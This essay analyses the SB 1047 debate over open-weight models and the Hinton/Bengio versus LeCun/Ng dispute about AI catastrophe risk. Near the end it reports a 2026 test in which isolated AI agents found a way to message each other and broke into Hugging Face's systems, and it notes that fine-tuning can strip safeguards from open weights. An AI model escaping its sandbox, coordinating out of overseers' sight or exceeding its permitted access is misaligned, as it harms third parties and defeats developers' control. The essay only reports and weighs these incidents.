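Mowshowitz replied to Lee, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." On this view, the law would block only models that could help someone kill large numbers of people once their safeguards were removed, and nobody should publish such models. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), Yoshua Bengio similarly argued that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm, which a developer cannot remedy by forbidding illegal activity in its terms of service.

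Lee granted that this made sense if the risks were truly existential, but found it more doubtful for ordinary ones. Mowshowitz's answer also depends on companies withholding only what the law forbids, but Lee expected cautious lawyers to withhold more.

The August amendments reduced the problem but did not remove it. They added the word "materially" to the test of whether a model had enabled a harm. In Calvin's example, the developer of a safe model would not be liable if a criminal turned it into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The drafting slip in the definition of derivatives might also have excluded cheap fine-tuned copies, if a court had read it literally. Even so, Brookings accepted that a jury might find it unreasonable to publish a model with dangerous capabilities and no restrictions, but added that this mattered only if existing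 negligence law did not already lead to the same result.

The bill would have meant testing, paperwork and some legal uncertainty for developers of models that stayed harmless after modification. It would probably have ruled out open release of any model that could materially help to cause a catastrophe. How much this would have harmed open-source development depends on how soon open models reach that level. LeCun thought the danger was remote, which should have made him less worried about the ban on open release, but no less worried about the legal uncertainty.

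Lee's claim that withholding a model might be the only way to comply also depends on how well safeguards hold up after release. People can still remove safeguards from downloaded weights, but researchers have found ways to make some safeguards last longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The models resisted a good deal of further training to restore that knowledge, although they could still use such information when a user supplied it. This approach is less promising for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

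Developers can also test modified versions of a model before they release its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this in 2025 for its gpt-oss models. OpenAI fine-tuned a model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this version fell short of the level it considered high-risk. SB 1047 would have required tests that accounted for later modifications, so the experiment suggests that a well-funded developer could have met that duty and still released the weights if its model passed.

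### Open releases since the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction that it would harm open models was never tested. Developers have kept publishing large models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. The French company Mistral published the weights of another trillion-parameter model in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

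A trillion parameters sounds like the kind of model SB 1047 was written for, but Kimi K2 would have been far below the threshold. It uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb applied earlier to Llama 3.1 gives:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3% of the bill's threshold, and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Models like this could have appeared whether or not Newsom signed the bill, which counts against LeCun's prediction that it would kill open-source AI. This is little evidence for or against Lee's narrower prediction, which concerned models above the threshold. Lee had acknowledged that the bill might be ineffective if developers learned to train strong models for less than $100 million.

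Meta became more reluctant to publish its models even without SB 1047. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of a few companies' hands. A year later, in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also told investors that Meta considered whether sharing its largest models mainly helped competitors. In April 2026 the company launched a model called Muse Spark without publishing its weights.

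Both reasons complicate the case against the bill. A company may stop publishing for commercial reasons that no legislature controls, and Meta's safety concern resembles the one Wiener wanted developers to take seriously. Other companies kept publishing open models after Meta pulled back. This only partly tests LeCun's warning, because SB 1047 would have applied to every developer doing business in California and could have affected those companies too.

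Amazon released Ergo eleven months after SB 53 took effect, so disclosure rules for developers have not stopped American companies from publishing weights. But SB 53 lacks the provisions on derivatives that Lee expected to worry Meta's lawyers, so experience under it doesn't settle the matter either. The EU's rules are somewhat closer to SB 1047 because they require risk assessments. Mistral published Large 4 less than three months after regulators gained the power to enforce those rules.

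## The dispute with Hinton and Bengio over the bill's premises

SB 1047's duties were worth having only if a large model might cause or materially enable a critical harm. Otherwise, developers would have paid to test for a danger that doesn't exist. LeCun and Ng thought the danger was imaginary or very distant, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought it was close enough to legislate for. Someone who agrees with Hinton and Bengio can still prefer to regulate applications, or worry about the bill's effect on open models, but then has to explain what else would prevent the harm.

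### The argument of autumn 2023

LeCun, Ng, Hinton and Bengio were arguing in public before Wiener introduced the bill. On 30 October 2023 the *Australian Financial Review* ran an interview with Ng under the headline *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger*, which is also the title of Best of AI's summary (2023). In the remarks quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), Ng doesn't use the word "lying". He says that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He was objecting to licensing, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). SB 1047 never required a licence, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

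By 1 November Hinton had answered on X. He wrote that Ng was calling extinction risk a big-tech conspiracy, and that one fact that did not fit this claim was that "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key" and ban open models to protect their business.

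Hinton's answer rebuts a conspiracy theory, but Ng's claim was narrower. In a Halloween letter that year, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng accepted that many worried people were sincere. LeCun wrote that some tech leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and that he had not used the word "lying", in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. He was harsher in a post to Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of massive lobbying and told the three scientists that their fear-mongering was giving the lobbyists ammunition.

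LeCun gave his reasons to the *Financial Times* that October. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* summarises his argument that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and that the models of the time could not plan, reason properly or understand the world. He said human-like AI would need several "conceptual breakthroughs", but he had "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in most areas, and he looked forward to it. He differed from Hinton and Bengio over how soon this would happen and whether people could control the result.

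### Who has to prove what

In his Halloween letter, Ng also wrote that he had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it might happen. He found their answers "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't disprove this, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and wipe us out.

In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argued that nobody knows how to make sure that a machine smarter than people would behave as its developers intend. With so much at stake, he argued, anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. He thought the arguments he had heard, including in many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun", fell well short of that standard.

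Neither rule works for every case. A legislature that followed Bengio's rule without limit could justify almost any precaution, and one that followed Ng's would have to wait until someone could describe the disaster in detail. The evidence required should also depend on how burdensome the precaution is. SB 1047 would have required tests and reasonable safeguards, which take less evidence to justify than a ban on training large models would.

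Bengio conceded that AI systems in 2024 reasoned and planned worse than people. But he argued that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, already planned better than people at that game, and that the missing step might be to combine that ability with a language model's knowledge. Most researchers, including Bengio, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to take decades to achieve. Laws and regulators take years to set up, so he thought it unwise to wait for certainty about when AI would catch up with people.

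### Letters for the bill, and LeCun's reply

On 7 August 2024 Bengio and Hinton endorsed SB 1047 together with Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw a real possibility that some would emerge "within years, rather than decades". They replied to investors who had dismissed the risks as science fiction that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because a company pays for tests, auditors and legal advice whether or not the harm ever happens.

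A week later, Bengio (2024) replied in *Fortune* to Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. A note beneath the essay discloses that Wiener's office helped arrange it. Bengio wrote that the bill's requirements stayed close to what leading companies had already promised voluntarily, and that a law would put them all on the same footing. He also wrote that society cannot let corporations "grade their own homework", which seems inconsistent with his praise, in the same essay, for a bill that relied on developers' own assessments of risk. The bill's compulsory outside audits addressed that concern better than the self-assessments did.

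His example of an open model was one that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This violated the developer's terms, but nobody could now withdraw the model. The example supports his point that a release is irreversible, but it is weaker support for SB 1047 because the bill's critical harms did not include that crime, grave as it is.

On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in a signed statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Hinton also signed it. The signatories believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also thought companies could feasibly test for such risks.

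Two days later LeCun wrote on X that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". LeCun was almost certainly writing about the employees, although VentureBeat presented the post as a direct response to Hinton, who it said had endorsed the bill the day before. Hinton was one of the most experienced researchers in the field, had no employer whose lead he could overestimate, and had publicly supported the bill since early August.

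### One in ten million

Ng had tried to put a number on the extinction risk in his December 2023 statement to the US Senate forum. He proposed breaking a catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. In his example, a leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years), other leading systems fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it gains the means to do it, such as nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100):

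1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Ng called this a hypothetical calculation to illustrate the method, and said it contained "debatable assumptions". He still believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small".

Ng's method is sensible, and more specific than much of what he was criticising, but the result is very sensitive to its inputs. Multiplying his figures is correct only if the second is the probability that other systems fail *given* that a leading system has gone rogue, and the third assumes that both have happened. Ng supported his second figure by citing people's growing ability to identify AI risks. But a system that pursued a hidden goal for long would probably be good at hiding it and at gaining access to things. The alternative figures below, like Ng's, are only illustrations.

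| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| A rogue system is likelier | 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A system that goes rogue is also good at hiding and at gaining access | 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both | 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/10 | 1 in 200 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommended averaging the product over the whole range of values that experts find plausible. Suppose somebody is 90% confident in Ng's row and gives the last row the other 10%. The average is

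0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/200 ≈ 1/2,000

which is about 5,000 times Ng's answer, and nearly all of it comes from the row this person thinks is probably wrong. Ng also counted only one route to extinction. Bengio's essay mentions a simpler one, in which a person deliberately gives the system a dangerous goal, and a full estimate would have to add such routes together.

Surveys give far higher numbers. Bengio cited one from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, half a million times Ng's figure. He thought such a poll deserved some weight but could not settle policy alone. Ng distrusted averages of opinion because people overestimate rare disasters they can easily picture. He is right that a survey of guesses is not a measurement, but his own three probabilities were also guesses.

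### Harms far short of extinction

All of this concerns the wrong risk for SB 1047. A critical harm under the bill could be a cyberattack on infrastructure that causes $500 million of damage. That could happen without making the Earth uninhabitable, so Ng's third step isn't needed. His first isn't needed either if a human criminal is using the model.

Ng treated these smaller catastrophes separately. He thought defenders generally have the advantage against cyberattacks, but he allowed one "realistic risk", that an attacker might have much better AI than its victim, as when a nation state attacks a regional bank. A small water utility would be in much the same position as the bank, and utilities are the kind of target the bill was meant to protect. Ng's remedy was to invest in AI-enabled defences and have the government spread good security practice.

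He compared making a biological weapon to winning an Olympic medal. ChatGPT can tell anyone how to win one (find a good coach, train hard), but winning remains very difficult. He also expected a warning, because AI would let pharmaceutical companies produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before it let a poorly funded terrorist create a dangerous organism.

The warning may not come in time, because a company has to put a new drug through years of trials before anyone can call it a cure, while a terrorist doesn't have to wait for trials. Progress in the laboratory would show up sooner, but regulators would have to be watching for it. In his July essay, Bengio points to another asymmetry: an attacker can prepare a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, before defenders have started looking for a treatment.

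### Who stood to gain

A month after the veto, Ng again discussed the motives for promoting fear of AI, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He wrote that companies that train large models can use fear to burden their open competitors, and that founders can use it to impress investors. Others can lobby for rules and then sell help complying with them, and he accused a prominent backer of SB 1047 of that conflict of interest.

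The companies' behaviour over SB 1047 fits this story badly. OpenAI, whose leaders LeCun had accused of seeking regulation for their own benefit, opposed the bill. Anthropic opposed it at first and, after amendments, said only that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* finds that most executives of the largest technology companies play down the extinction risk.

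LeCun had a stake in Meta's open models, and Ng had one in start-ups that build on other companies' models. LeCun's belief in open models may well have come before his stake in them. In June 2026 he recalled arguing "vehemently" inside Meta for the release of Llama 2 while its leaders were still undecided.

A legislator can't judge from anyone's motives whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid, because a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and a scientist who gave up a job to speak freely can be mistaken. Ng wrote in the same letter that motives are hard to guess and that arguments of substance carry the most weight. Motives matter more when only the company can see the evidence, as with an unreleased model, which is a reason to let outsiders test it.

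### What they say now

None of the four has changed sides. LeCun has left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build a different kind of AI. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through large language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He also accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, and said that anyone who wanted to block the technology as dangerous was a "medieval obscurantist", like those who resisted the printing press. He made a similar charge in a 2023 talk, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-month pause*, when he called a proposed pause in training "a new wave of obscurantism".

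Ng wrote in March 2026, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction but deeply disagreed with them. He added that the extinction argument had largely failed with the public because "our community beat it back". This was premature, as a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September set off a wave of alarm, which Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, described as the dominant discourse within weeks. Ng called the warnings science fiction and a public-relations effort to shape regulation, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

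Bengio warned of "huge dangers" in November (CBS News, 2026, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). Hinton also remains deeply concerned. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, described LeCun as the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not. Outside that group, LeCun has support from Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, who told Cerf that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and shares LeCun's low opinion of the young people at AI companies who worry about it.

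### The 2024 predictions against the record

LeCun may still be right that human-level AI needs new methods. But the employees whose view he called distorted had warned of two particular dangers, and neither requires a machine as intelligent as a person in every respect. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction*, in Korean). That exception is large, because cyberattacks exploit flaws in software, and Anthropic's Mythos had by then shown how good a model can be at finding them. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but this is less reassuring when the weights are open, because anyone can undo that training with more fine-tuning.

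The employees have a weaker case on biological weapons. Anthropic restricts what its strongest model will do in biology, which is evidence that the company fears misuse but doesn't show what any attacker has managed to do.

The most striking evidence on hacking came from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI evaluated unreleased models on a benchmark that asks AI agents to exploit a software flaw. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's own newsletter, reports that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to message each other, and that hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents under test at Anthropic, Google and Meta also went beyond what their developers intended that year.

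LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He has a point, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, and the episode can be explained without a machine that wants to dominate. But his point hardly counts against SB 1047. If better engineering by the developer would have made the break-in "totally preventable", as LeCun says, then a duty on developers to take reasonable care falls on the right people.

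The episode also poses a problem for Ng's distinction between technology and applications. OpenAI's agents were still being tested and had no customers when they broke into Hugging Face's servers, so by his definition they were technology, not an application. A law regulating only applications would not have covered them, although Hugging Face could still have relied on ordinary negligence and computer crime law.
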